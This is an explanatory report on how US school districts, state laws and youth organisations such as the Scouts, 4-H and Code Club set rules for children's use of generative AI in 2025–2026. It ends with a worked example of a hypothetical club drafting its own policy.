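### What the rules leave to schools, and to clubs

Even the most detailed of these laws leaves most decisions to schools, as before. Utah requires teachers to use approved tools but leaves the approval to districts. ExcelinEd notes that vetting still falls heavily on districts, and that most proposed state laws don't require suppliers to show that they have tested their tools for bias, accuracy and reliability. Maryland's scoring guide will help a little. Delaware has gone further with a state laboratory that tests AI tools for districts, according to K-12 Dive.

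Schools also have to turn general legal requirements into specific instructions. Oklahoma requires student-facing tools to suit pupils' age and development, but the act doesn't specify whether a chatbot suits a ten-year-old. A district that copies the state's phrase into its own policy still hasn't told teachers whether their ten-year-old pupils may use a chatbot.

Almost none of these rules apply to youth organisations. Ohio, Oklahoma, Maryland, Idaho, Virginia and Utah require school authorities to adopt an AI policy, but a scout troop there doesn't have to write one. It still has to follow data protection and child protection law.

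Idaho's law indirectly affects some clubs because it requires each district's policy to govern pupils' use of generative AI in school buildings, on school grounds and on school-issued devices. The policy therefore applies to pupils at a coding club that rents a classroom after school, even if the club's volunteers have never seen it. It also applies when the children use their school laptops at a library on Saturday. The club leader would do well to ask the school for a copy before the first session.

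The EU's AI Act covers any organisation that uses AI in its work, including clubs and charities as well as schools. But its education rules apply to educational institutions, which usually means bodies that national authorities recognise, and a summer camp normally isn't one. The Act's ban on emotion recognition therefore stops a camp from using software to judge the moods of its paid staff, because the camp is their workplace, but probably doesn't protect the campers. Data protection law would still make it very hard for the camp to justify scanning campers' faces.

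England's statutory safeguarding guidance binds schools and colleges. The Department for Education publishes separate, voluntary safeguarding guidance for clubs, tutors and other out-of-school settings. No government rule covers whether a club leader may let a group of 12-year-olds use a chatbot, so she would have to start with the supplier's terms and her own organisation's policy.

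## How large school districts reached their decisions

According to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026), most US school districts had avoided banning AI. In the second half of 2026, several large districts restricted it, and one banned a chatbot it had introduced only weeks earlier.

### New York, from block to moratorium

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released it. The education department said it was worried about the chatbot's effect on learning and the safety and accuracy of its answers. Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT in December, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same.

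New York's block on ChatGPT lasted about four months. In May 2023 David Banks, then chancellor of the school system, announced that he was ready to "embrace" the tool and wrote that the first reaction had overlooked its potential. The district had little research to draw on for either decision, since the Turkish trial of GPT Base did not start until that autumn.

For almost three years after that, schools had no comprehensive central rules on AI, and some received tools that nobody at the school had asked for. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said at the September announcement that he had received dozens of complaints in one year from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. He said the teachers and the principal didn't want the programs either, and that a small group in the education department was pushing them (full record in New York City Mayor's Office,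 *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and chose Kamar Samuels as chancellor. In March the department published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. It put almost everything pupils might do with AI under yellow, which left the decision to the teacher, so teachers still had no ruling from the department on whether their classes could use chatbots.

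Opponents of classroom AI had already organised when the draft came out. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, pupils and parents formed in autumn 2025, wanted all classroom AI stopped for two years. Parents signed petitions, wrote to council members and demanded a moratorium at a very long meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, the school system's governing board. The city also ran a public survey. In June Samuels postponed the guidance and admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and over the summer the department stopped buying software.

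The March draft came from Mamdani's own administration and from the same chancellor who dropped it, so the change of mayor explains less of this than it might seem to. Mamdani said in September that the draft was only meant to begin a conversation, but that is hard to reconcile with "missed the mark". It is more likely that the parents' lobbying changed the policy, probably helped by the mayor's existing distrust of technology companies.

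On 2 September, eight days before the start of term, Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium. Asked why he hadn't chosen the two years parents wanted, he said the city would look at the results after one year and could then extend or amend the policy.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit. Independent evidence is indeed scarce, but that doesn't show that AI harms these pupils, and the trials that found harm mostly involved older pupils, whom the moratorium doesn't cover. He justified treating teenagers differently by comparing AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old is old enough to use but a six-year-old is not. Most parents would accept that, but it doesn't explain why the moratorium should cover pupils only up to grade 8.

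### The terms of New York's moratorium

New York City schools may not use any software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through grade 8. The moratorium runs through the 2026–27 school year. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, or two thirds of the school system, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

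Pupils with disabilities keep the technology named in their Individualized Education Program or in a 504 plan, a similar document for disabled pupils who don't need special education. The screen-time limits don't apply to these pupils. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of eye-tracking software, which lets pupils with severe cerebral palsy write whole papers by moving their eyes. A teacher who thinks a tool outside the plan would help can raise it with the school's coordinator for these plans. Pupils who are learning English also keep the tools they need, including an app called "Hello!" that translates between them, their teachers and their parents.

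High school pupils must complete two 45-minute modules on AI each year, covering how it works, bias, data privacy and appropriate use. Beijing requires at least eight hours a year. Pupils on career courses may use the AI tools their course requires if a teacher supervises them. They and pupils in the five pilots take a longer AI literacy course.

The table gives the usage figures for the pilots from New York City Public Schools.

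| Pilot | What pupils do | Time per pupil per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence, in English lessons | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Practise maths with step-by-step coaching, in class only | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Work through texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for one assignment and check the output for bias and faulty reasoning | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
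| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Spend a semester building an AI project about a community problem | One class period |

It isn't quite clear whether these figures are limits. The Mayor's Office presents most of them as maximums, and Mamdani promised that no pupil would spend more than 45 minutes a week on a pilot. But the school system calls them "examples of expected usage" on its page, and a teacher who reads only that page could take 40 minutes of Brisk as a target.

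Any high school may apply for any pilot, and officials review each application separately. A pupil may take part in only one pilot, and a school may enter at most five classes. The city has capped participation at 50,000 pupils, about 5% of the school system, and a trained teacher must directly supervise all use.

Mamdani also said that none of the five is a chatbot. They are more limited than ChatGPT, but Edia coaches pupils through a problem and asks them to explain their reasoning, much as GPT Tutor did in the Turkish trial. The time limits and the teacher in the room seem to matter more than whether the software counts as a chatbot.

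Staff may still use AI for planning and administration if the tool has passed the city's privacy and security review. They may not use it to grade, monitor behaviour, or decide who moves up a grade or graduates. Qualified professionals must write special education documents and provide any counselling. Samuels said the guidance for teachers hadn't changed since March, so the spring's protests changed only the rules for pupils.

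Reporters asked twice how the city would enforce the policy, but Mamdani named no penalty for pupils or teachers. He said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to follow it. Schools must tell families when their children join a pilot or a career programme that uses AI.

### What New York can learn by April 2027

A new Technology in Schools Coalition, which includes pupils, teachers, parents, elected officials, union representatives and technology experts, will recommend what to do next. Its report is due in April 2027. Mamdani said the city would spend the year studying AI's effects and then follow the results.

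All five pilots are in high schools, so they can't provide much evidence about the children the moratorium covers. The city also can't easily measure how the moratorium affects younger pupils, because it applies to all of them at once and leaves no similar group to compare them with. If grade 5 test scores rise next summer, nobody will know whether the cause was the AI ban, the new screen-time limits or something else. The coalition will probably have to decide about 2-K to grade 8 on much the same evidence that Mamdani had in September.

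The evidence on high schools could be better, though the school system was still developing its evaluation plan when it published the policy. Schools that volunteer for a pilot are likely to have keener teachers than other schools, so simply comparing the two groups would make the software look more effective than it is. If classes apply for more than the 50,000 places available, the city could assign places by lottery and compare the classes that got them with those that didn't. This would cost the city almost nothing and give researchers an independent trial, though only of high school pupils.

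Schools need to know the rules for September, so the coalition will also have to write its report before the school year ends, when some of the semester-long Intel projects may still be under way.

### Los Angeles blocks AI before the board knows

Los Angeles announced its own moratorium almost by accident, a few hours after New York. On 2 September, at the first meeting of a new school board committee on AI, the chief academic officer and the head of technology mentioned that the district was already blocking generative AI for all pupils on its devices, which board members had not known.

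Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators imposed the block on student AI use on their own authority. They considered it in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time, which included a ban on screens before grade 2. But the June resolution set no limits on AI and instead created a committee to work out what they should be.

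Under the previous policy, pupils aged 13 and over could use AI at school with supervision, once they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, thought that policy was still in force. She and another member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the block, but Melvoin said he felt "some discomfort" because the decision hadn't come from the board. He also told officials to publicise the decision.

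Parents learned of the decision at the same moment. According to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, members of the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium, but rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district. Families who had no reason to attend a committee meeting, including those whose teenagers had been using AI in class the previous spring, had to find out from the news or from a blocked page.

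Officials gave fairly general reasons. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, called AI an emerging technology and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decisions. Teachers may still use AI on district devices.

The district had more reason than most to be careful, because its chatbot had failed two years earlier. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched Ed, a talking cartoon sun that was supposed to guide each pupil to lessons and tell parents about grades and attendance. AllHere, a small company, built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. By June AllHere had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had already paid roughly $3 million, switched the chatbot off after about three months.

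A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that Ed had shared pupils' personal information with outside companies when it didn't need to. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors by lying about the company's revenue and customers.

Ed ran too briefly to show much about whether chatbots help children learn. The district's mistake was to rely on a very young company for a service meant for hundreds of thousands of families. A privacy questionnaire might not have caught that problem. Someone had to ask whether AllHere's finances would last as long as the contract, and what would happen to the data if they didn't.

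The committee, which has three of the seven board members, is working on long-term rules. It is scheduled to meet on 9 December and in January, March and April 2027, and the board is due to vote on the committee's recommendations next year. Gonez said she didn't expect the pause to last forever.

### Frederick County goes further than its staff advised

The elected school board in Frederick County, Maryland, decided its rules on pupils' use of AI by a vote. In July 2026 the school system had not endorsed any AI tool but was considering Gemini, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. When the school year began, middle and high school pupils could use Gemini with a teacher's permission, while other AI sites stayed blocked.

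Scott Murphy, the district's curriculum director, said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards. That is plausible, since Common Sense Media also rated Gemini's data handling "low risk", although it rated the school version "high risk" overall. But TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026) reports two problems unrelated to privacy. Nobody had warned parents, and teachers couldn't switch Gemini off on pupils' devices. This made it hard to enforce the rule that pupils needed a teacher's permission to use it.

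By September the board was choosing between a ban up to grade 5, which the district's leadership recommended, and a ban up to grade 8. At the meeting on 7 October most members seemed to favour grade 8. *AI pause in schools necessary* (2026), a reprinted editorial in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette that supports the outcome, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Four teachers from one high school and a former student member of the board spoke for a ban in every grade. The mood changed when the current student member, Thora Mintz, then said that she would also prefer a full ban.

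Two board members agreed with her, and the president said he would vote only for a full ban. The member who had proposed stopping at grade 8 then replaced his motion with a new one, which passed 6–1 (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*). Mintz was speaking to the people who had to vote that evening, whereas the 98 teenagers who wrote AI rules in Boston in July had no district to adopt them.

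Rae Gallagher, who cast the vote against, said that Gemini already had guardrails, was useful as a study aid, and that high school pupils might be less prepared for college without it. The editorial doesn't mention any research that either side presented. Most of the discussion seems to have been about what teachers and pupils had seen. Those observations are a reasonable guide to whether pupils were misusing Gemini, but they give little indication of whether a better-run version could help them.

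The ban also has exceptions. Pupils may use AI for lessons about AI, where a course or extracurricular activity requires it, as an accommodation for a disability, and wherever the superintendent approves it. Under the last exception, the superintendent could allow Gemini again without another vote, though doing so this year would be risky for her.

Maryland's law set a deadline of 22 October for local AI policies, so Frederick's board had to adopt one that month. The law didn't encourage a ban.

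### Fairfax and Seattle stop short of a full ban

Fairfax County, Virginia, which has about 180,000 pupils, acted before New York or Los Angeles. FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* traces the debate to autumn 2025, when the district announced it would pilot a version of ChatGPT for teachers. On 16 July 2026 the elected board barred elementary pupils from using generative AI.

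The original motion would have covered secondary pupils as well. Board chair Robyn Lady could accept a ban up to grade 8 but asked what it would mean for a child writing a paper in Word: "How do you turn off grammar check?" Other members wanted to protect projects such as an award-winning app that secondary pupils had built to detect bias in news stories. The board settled on guardrails for older pupils instead. Melanie Meren thought this too weak and argued that a design program with built-in AI belongs in the same category as ChatGPT because both let pupils avoid the hard work.

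The board couldn't resolve that argument, partly because nobody knew which AI features were on the district's devices. It told the superintendent to produce a full inventory by 14 January 2027. Elementary teachers therefore have to enforce the ban for half a school year before they see a list of what it covers, but if the board had waited for the inventory, young children would have kept using the unlisted features. The rules stay in force until the board adopts a formal policy, probably with advice from a technology committee that it set up in the spring after parents complained.

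In Seattle the superintendent made the decision. Seattle Public Schools blocked ChatGPT on pupils' devices early in 2023 and unblocked it that autumn. On its page explaining the reversal, the district calls the chatbot a "transformative technology". According to Worobec and Cruickshank (2026), in *SPS Takes Microsoft Money to Push Generative AI in Classrooms*, the district introduced lessons on AI in August 2026, paid for by a $75,000 Microsoft grant that came with three years of Copilot for staff and high school pupils. They write for a newsletter run by parents, and Worobec helped to organise the campaign against AI in the city's schools, so their choice of examples is not neutral.

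Last spring, children at an elementary school used MagicSchool, an AI program for schools, to write plays, although the writing was presumably meant to be part of the lesson. The children then memorized and performed the plays. A parent who objected reported that her family could not opt out.

In September Seattle's superintendent, Ben Shuldiner, declined to follow New York, saying he wanted to see how AI worked in practice first. On 4 November, the day parents rallied outside the district's headquarters for a moratorium, he announced a partial reversal. Since 9 November the district has blocked Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and all other unapproved AI tools in every grade (Clarridge, 2026, *Seattle schools are pulling back on classroom tech*). Pupils can still use MagicSchool, which the district has approved, so the children who wrote their plays with AI could do so again.

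Shuldiner said he had visited more than 100 schools and seen too many devices used for things unrelated to the curriculum, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Public Schools expands screen-time limits, blocks YouTube for elementary students* (2026). That is a good reason for the limits on YouTube and Minecraft that he announced at the same time, but it has much less to do with whether MagicSchool helps anyone write. Cruickshank's *SPS Digs In As Community Demands Tech Policy Change* (2026) reports that Evan Briggs, a school board member, told administrators their presentation was "based on vibes" and complained that they had no data to justify using AI. Briggs has a point, though most of the districts that banned AI also lacked data to justify their decision.

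Portland, Oregon, a district of similar size, paused generative AI in June and gave itself up to two years to write a lasting policy.

### Denver, Chicago and Utah

Some districts have acted against a single product. Denver told its school community on 9 January 2026 that it would block ChatGPT for pupils from the following week. Denver Public Schools' *ChatGPT Student Access Blocked Effective Next Week* (2026) cites two planned changes to the product: group chats for up to 20 people, which could expose pupils to bullying that no adult would see, and adult content. The district did not have to settle whether AI is good for learning, and parents could check its reasons against OpenAI's own announcements. However, the district has to make a new assessment whenever a supplier changes a product.

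Chicago voters had an indirect say through the school board election in November. Before the election, about half the candidates signed a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms, according to News From The States. That is three times as long as New York's moratorium. The pledge will become policy only if the new members adopt it after they take office in January 2027, around the time New York and Los Angeles are deciding whether to keep their own policies.

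Utah's State Board of Education has arranged with Google to offer Gemini for Education to public schools from the 2026–27 school year. Each district decides whether to accept. Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* reports that about 680,000 pupils and 28,000 educators could get access.

Far fewer pupils than that are likely to use it, because the figure includes every grade from kindergarten and the state's model policy must rule out nearly all classroom screen time for the youngest. Districts have until July 2027 to adopt a policy, so some may start using Gemini a year before they have rules for it. Frederick did something similar, and its experience suggests that a Utah district should at least tell parents first and check that teachers can turn the chatbot off.

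### Who decided, and what parents were told

| District | Restriction | Who decided | Main reason given | How parents heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Student-facing generative AI banned up to grade 8 for a year, limited in high school | Mayor and chancellor | No independent evidence of benefit; young children need human teaching | Announcement eight days before term, after a consultation |
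| Los Angeles | Generative AI blocked on district devices for all pupils for a year | Senior officials | The spirit of the board's vote on screen time | At a committee meeting, with the block already in place |
| Frederick | AI banned in all grades, with exceptions | Elected board | AI's effects on children and their learning | At a public meeting, after weeks of debate |
| Fairfax | Generative AI banned in elementary schools | Elected board | AI features in use without an inventory or a policy | At a public meeting, after months of debate |
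| Seattle | Gemini and unapproved AI blocked in all grades | Superintendent | Overreliance on technology, seen on school visits | Announcement five days before the block |

Elected boards were not consistently stricter or looser than officials. Frederick's board banned more than its staff recommended, while staff in Los Angeles went further than anything the board had voted for. Campaigners got much of what they wanted in both places. Boards have to argue in public, so a parent in Fairfax can find out why secondary pupils kept their access and who disagreed. There is no comparable argument about the block for parents in Los Angeles to find, because officials decided on it before any debate took place.

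The five districts relied mainly on complaints, classroom visits and the discovery that they had lost track of which products contained AI. None relied mainly on a trial of what children learn, and for the younger grades they hardly could have. The evidence they had can establish that teachers can't switch off a tool or that a class used one to write its plays, and a district can act on either without waiting for researchers. It can't establish how long a ban should last, which may be why New York and Los Angeles followed the calendar and set their moratoriums at one school year.

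Most of the anger began when schools introduced AI, well before any district restricted it. Parents in Frederick got no warning about Gemini, parents in New York found their children talking to reading software, and a family in Seattle who asked about the AI plays learned they could not opt out. Telling parents in advance might have spared these districts some of the reversals, although it would also have started the argument sooner.

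In Anne Arundel County, Maryland, superintendent Mark Bedell promised to listen to families before recommending a policy, and in November he was holding meetings at schools around the county. *Ban it or embrace it?* (Calefati, 2026) reports that the parents who came were divided.

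## How youth organisations outside school set their rules

Youth organisations face the same decisions about AI as school districts but have far fewer people to make them. A volunteer who runs an evening club around a job elsewhere rarely has an IT department to vet a tool, a contract that binds the supplier or a filter on the hall's wifi. Youth Scotland's *AI and Youth Work* (2025), a briefing for community youth groups, lists volunteer time, funding and reporting as well-known difficulties. It suggests that AI could help with grant applications, session plans and governance policies, which are all tasks for adults.

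Children also attend youth organisations by choice. *Artificial Intelligence in Youth Work* (2026) describes youth work as built on trust, relationships and voluntary engagement, and notes that European AI policy has dealt with schools, employment and public administration but largely left out youth work. Voluntary attendance makes consent more meaningful than it is at school, because a family that dislikes the club's chatbot can refuse without the child missing a compulsory lesson. A child who has one bad evening with a chatbot may also leave the club.

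Youth organisations also have different aims from schools. A maths teacher can ask whether a tool raised test scores, but a Scout leader mostly wants children to try hard at something and make friends. A chatbot could probably write a funnier campfire sketch than six 11-year-olds, but if they used it they would miss the arguing and rewriting that are the point of the activity.

Clubs often put 10-year-olds and 14-year-olds in one group, though OpenAI and Microsoft set a minimum age of 13. The adults running the clubs may also feel unprepared. According to the National Youth Agency's *Comprehensive free toolkit responds to sector knowledge and confidence gaps*, half of 371 youth workers said they knew how to add digital activities to existing sessions, and 73% said they knew how to safeguard young people during digital ones. Volunteers without youth work training may well be less confident.

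### The Scouts in Britain and America

Britain's Scout Association lets local trustee boards decide whether to use generative AI tools and makes them responsible for the risks. Its *Using Generative AI* endorses no tool but offers eight principles to groups that go ahead.

The most useful principle for children's safety is never to enter personal, sensitive or confidential data into AI tools, so a leader shouldn't paste allergy details into a chatbot to get a camp rota. Volunteers should also check what the AI produces and tell colleagues when they have used it. They should keep the Association's logos, images and text out of AI tools, so asking an image generator to redraw the Scout logo for a poster goes against the guidance. The other principles cover security, offensive prompts, add-ons from other companies, and uses such as bullying or impersonation.

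All of this guidance is for adult volunteers. None of the principles mentions children using AI themselves, so if a patrol of 12-year-olds wants to use ChatGPT to plan a hike, their leader can look up the supplier's minimum age but has no Scout rule to follow.

Trustees know their own group, which is a good reason to let them decide. But each board has to read the same supplier's terms for itself, while the national body could read them once for thousands of groups.

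Scouting America launched a merit badge in AI in October 2025. According to its *Scouts BSA Develops New Tech Merit Badges* (2025), the badge works with the organisation's Scoutly chatbot to give Scouts "real experience with AI tools". Troop leaders therefore don't have to choose a chatbot for the badge. But the organisation that wrote the badge also promotes the chatbot, so a leader who wonders whether it suits an 11-year-old would do well to try it first.

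### What 4-H members may use AI for

4-H is an American youth programme that state universities run through their outreach offices. Members raise animals, sew, cook or build things and often show the results to judges at a fair. Its state programmes have written some of the most detailed rules on what children themselves may do with AI.

Ohio 4-H covers AI use in one paragraph. Members may use AI to extend their learning and help create a project, much as they might ask another member or an adult for help, and they should acknowledge it when they show the work. The comparison is helpful because 4-H families are used to working out how much a parent may do. But a parent eventually gets tired or tells the child to try, while a chatbot will keep going until the whole project is finished.

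Colorado 4-H's *Using Artificial Intelligence in 4-H Project Work* compares AI to bookends. Members can use it to brainstorm at the start and tidy the formatting at the end, but they should create what comes in between. AI use is optional. The guide also allows AI for planning a presentation, making a chart and designing an experiment, although designing an experiment seems to be part of the work members should do themselves.

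Its bans are unusually specific, so a judge can apply them without guessing how much the AI contributed. Members shouldn't use AI for historical pictures, for medical or veterinary diagrams, or for crochet, knitting and sewing patterns, because AI-generated patterns often don't work. They also shouldn't use it for recipes, especially for canning, where a bad method can make the food dangerous to eat.

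Any project that uses AI or another outside source without citing it faces disqualification. Adults who help must check that people did most of the work, that a person can take responsibility for its accuracy, that the member has acknowledged the AI, and that a reader can tell the member's part from the AI's.

Colorado 4-H gives weaker guidance on who may use AI tools. Its list of common tools describes what ChatGPT, Midjourney and others do but omits their minimum ages. It does suggest trying AI with a parent or trusted leader, who might check the age limits.

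Connecticut's programme, UConn 4-H, deals with privacy more directly. It tells members never to give an AI tool their full name, address, phone number or school, and to avoid uploading documents that identify them. They should involve a trusted adult the first time they use AI, when they prepare an entry for a fair, and whenever they are unsure. They may use AI to brainstorm, to understand a difficult idea, or to translate or simplify a text, but not to write a full speech, record book or application essay. They should enter art made solely with AI only in a class for AI work. The rules of a particular event override these rules, so members have to read both.

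UConn 4-H follows its own disclosure rule by noting at the end of its policy that staff used ChatGPT in July 2025 to compare other organisations' policies and suggest wording, and then reviewed the result. Small clubs will often write their policies the same way, which is fine if somebody checks that the club can do what the draft promises.

Michigan 4-H published separate guidance for volunteers and for young people in September 2025. The volunteer guidance answers common questions from volunteers, judges and staff about helping members use AI safely. The youth guidance covers ethical practice, skills and fairness across project categories. Clubs should also consider the tools adults use, because an AI note-taker records everyone in a meeting and could send a child's voice and remarks to a supplier even if she has never used a chatbot.

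In Indiana, Purdue Extension's *Navigating AI in 4-H* has members fill in an agreement. They can promise to name the tool, explain how it helped and show their own thinking, and they can add their own rules. They then discuss with the club whether everyone expects the same things. This gives the children some say in the rules, and 12-year-olds are probably more likely to keep a rule they have argued about.

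Most of these 4-H rules are about honesty and fairness, as one would expect in competitions. They rely on children admitting what they did, though a judge can often tell whether a member understands her work by asking how she made it. The rules are less useful to a club with no competitions, where it matters little who made something and the main concerns are what the chatbot shows the children and what they tell it.

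### Organisations that teach AI without a rule on using it

Several large youth organisations have AI activities or advice but don't appear to have published a rule on children's own use. BBC Newsround's *Girlguides to learn about artificial intelligence for new badges* reported that Girlguiding, the British organisation for girls, was working with Google on sessions for members aged 4 to 18. Girlguiding's *Digital safeguarding policy* (2024) doesn't mention AI. It requires adult volunteers, adult members and staff to do everything possible to stop access to inappropriate content on devices they use for Girlguiding, and to report any safeguarding concern to headquarters within 24 hours. Both duties would apply if a chatbot upset a Brownie, but neither determines whether Brownies may use chatbots.

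In the US, Girl Scouts' *Activities A*, part of a set of safety checklists for activities such as aerial fitness and skiing, includes an entry on digital technology. The entry mentions AI only as something a group might like to explore. Girls and their caregivers must agree to an internet safety pledge, and adults monitor the websites. Archery requires the regional council's approval and some training, but digital technology requires neither, at any age. Requiring neither is reasonable for making a website but less so for using an open chatbot.

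Boys & Girls Clubs of America runs a programme with Google called Meet LEA, which it says teaches members to think critically about generative AI and helps staff plan activities. The organisation doesn't seem to have published rules on which tools members may use or from what age. Written rules would be worth having because Google makes the kind of tool that the programme introduces. Boys & Girls Village, a separate charity, allows its staff to use only one AI tool, Gemini, and only through the charity's own account.

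AI guidance for camps is mostly about running the camp. The American Camp Association has published an article on using ChatGPT for tasks such as thinking up weekly themes, but apparently no rule on campers' use. JCamp 180's *Checklist for Creating AI Policies in Camps*, written for Jewish camps, contains two sample policies. Between them, they require parents' consent for data collection, a team to oversee the tools, and a response to complaints within two weeks. Neither covers a camper using a chatbot.

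The samples need editing before a camp adopts them. One rules out AI for decisions about whether a child takes part, while the other forbids this only "without direct human review". The first, which covers camp operations, also allows photo-sharing services that use facial recognition. This software has to scan every face in a photo to find matches, so it also scans children whose parents refused consent. To honour a refusal, a camp has to keep the child out of photos or not use the feature.

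The National Youth Agency's *Digital Youth Work Standards* (2025) apply to youth work in England. Under the standards, organisations should have written policies, assess risks regularly, use tested tools and comply with data protection law, and they are encouraged to involve young people in writing the policies. The standards cover AI mainly as a topic for the programme and don't seem to include a separate rule on its use, so a club could follow them whether or not it uses a chatbot.

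Code Club, a network of children's coding clubs supported by the Raspberry Pi Foundation, sets limits project by project. Code Club (2024) chose ten short AI projects with quality, data security and the ethics of AI training in mind. In the image project, children write prompts for Adobe Firefly, which requires an account that under-13s can't open, according to Code Club (2025). Another project, which runs a language model on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, isn't recommended for under-13s. Other projects use no generative AI.

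I think age advice suits volunteers best when it comes with the activity they are about to run. The Raspberry Pi Foundation also applies its safeguarding policy to the clubs and their volunteers. A club that meets in a public library may also have to follow the library's computer rules.

| Organisation | Whose use the rules cover | Main limits relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Scout Association | Adult volunteers | No personal data; check the output; be open about using AI |
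| Ohio 4-H | Children | AI supports the member's work and doesn't replace it; acknowledge it |
| Colorado 4-H | Children and the adults who help them | No AI recipes, patterns, or historical or medical images; disqualification for uncited use |
| UConn 4-H | Children | No full speeches or record books; no personal details; an adult at first use |
| Michigan 4-H | Children, with advice for the adults who help them | Safe and responsible use; fairness across project categories |
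| Girlguiding | Adults | General online safety duties; no rule on AI |
| Girl Scouts | Children and adults | Internet safety pledge; adults monitor websites; no rule on AI |
| JCamp 180 | Camp staff and operations | Parental consent for data; people review AI output |
| Code Club | Children | Minimum age of 13 for some projects |

### When a school's rules reach a club

A club may have to follow a school's AI policy even if its volunteers don't work for the school. New York City Public Schools, for example, requires community organisations to follow its AI and screen-time policies when they teach during school hours in school buildings or contracted settings. Contracted programmes for very young children must also follow the technology rules in a separate handbook.

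The school system has promised after-school programmes only guidance in line with its policy, and it doesn't appear to have published that guidance. It also wants the hours after school to be "grounded in relationship and skill development".

A theatre group that teaches grade 7 in a school hall at 11 a.m. therefore can't let the children use a chatbot to write a scene, but the moratorium doesn't bind the same group if it returns to the hall at 4 p.m. Until the guidance appears, it is sensible to keep to the moratorium for children up to grade 8, since the guidance is unlikely to be much looser.

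The policy doesn't make clear whether the group's leader could type the prompts herself during school hours. It allows adults to lead a group using a computer or smart board but doesn't specifically mention showing children a chatbot's answers, so she should ask the principal. A coding group may be exempt from the screen time limits if the school system has approved its lessons centrally, but the ban on generative AI would still apply.

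Elsewhere, which rules apply can depend on the building or the device, as under Idaho's law and the Los Angeles block. A club that meets in its own hall and uses its own laptops is outside all of these rules, but it shouldn't become a place where children have a chatbot write essays their teachers told them to write alone.

### One club works through the decision

The Harbour Club is a hypothetical charity in an English town. It has eight volunteers and 24 members aged 10 to 14. Fifteen of the members are under 13. Priya, the only paid employee, works 12 hours a week. The members are making a comic, and Tom, a volunteer, wants them to use an image generator for the pictures and a chatbot for the story.

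Priya first asks Tom what the members would get out of using AI on the comic. She doesn't accept a better-looking comic as a good enough reason, because they come to the club to draw and argue about the plot. Tom also says that most of them already use chatbots and have little idea how they work. Priya accepts that reason, so the comic will stay handmade and the club will spend two separate evenings on AI.

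They then look for ways to teach this without AI accounts. In one Code Club project, children sort dinosaurs on paper using a decision tree, a method some software also uses. In another, called Doodle detector, they draw objects and train a model to recognise them. This project needs only a computer. In a third, they train a model to respond to voice commands, but Priya would have to find out where the recordings go. Tom picks the dinosaur and doodle projects for the first evening.

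Neither project shows the children a chatbot confidently giving a wrong answer, so the second evening needs a live example. Colorado 4-H suggests asking an AI tool to prove something absurd, such as that ostriches can fly higher than airplanes, and then looking up the sources it gives. A good chatbot in 2026 will probably just correct the claim. Tom tries it at home and finds that questions about the town's history produce wrong answers more often, and the members can check those answers in a local history book. For pictures, he borrows Colorado 4-H's idea of generating an image of a bee inside a hive and asking how realistic it is.

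Only nine members are old enough for an Adobe account, and Priya doesn't want to split the group by age. The club also can't consent on parents' behalf, as an American school sometimes can. Priya considers running a language model on a Raspberry Pi. This would solve the data problem by keeping every message in the hall, but it wouldn't make the answers any more suitable for a ten-year-old.

Priya decides to open one account for each tool in the club's name, and only adults use these accounts. Members write their questions on paper and Tom types them, leaving out names, schools and anything else about a child. Nobody uploads a photograph. Priya switches off training on the club's chats where the supplier allows it, and she deletes the chats afterwards. She writes half a page on what information goes to each supplier, what could go wrong and what the club will do about it.

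The club doesn't need a consent form because no child uses the tools and nobody enters personal details. Priya still emails parents a week ahead with the names of the tools and two sample questions. Any member can carry on drawing at the weekly drawing table instead, so no one has to sit out.

On the night, groups of eight members take 20-minute turns. Tom types with the screen facing him and turns it round once he has read the answer or seen the picture. A second volunteer sits with the group and watches the children, because Tom is watching the screen. The other volunteers run the drawing table.

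The club also has to decide what happens when something goes wrong. If a picture is unsuitable, Tom closes it and tells Priya that evening, and she tells the parents of any child who saw it. If somebody types in a child's details, Priya deletes the chat and works out whether she must report a data breach to the regulator. By law, she has 72 hours to report one that is likely to put anyone at risk.

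Worries about a child can't wait that long. In a Girl Scouts survey (2026), half of the girls aged 11 to 13 had asked AI for help when they felt sad, anxious or lonely, so a session about chatbots may well prompt a child to talk about something that happened at home. Volunteers tell the safeguarding lead straight away, as they would after any other session. Girlguiding's 24 hours is a good outer limit for reports, but JCamp 180's two weeks would suit only a minor complaint, such as one about a newsletter. The club also names a trustee to contact if Priya, the safeguarding lead, is away or the concern is about her.

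The trustees sign off the policy and approve each tool by name. Priya shouldn't approve her own proposal, even though she knows the most about it. Once the trustees have agreed, she can approve session plans, but volunteers may not add a tool just because it looks fun.

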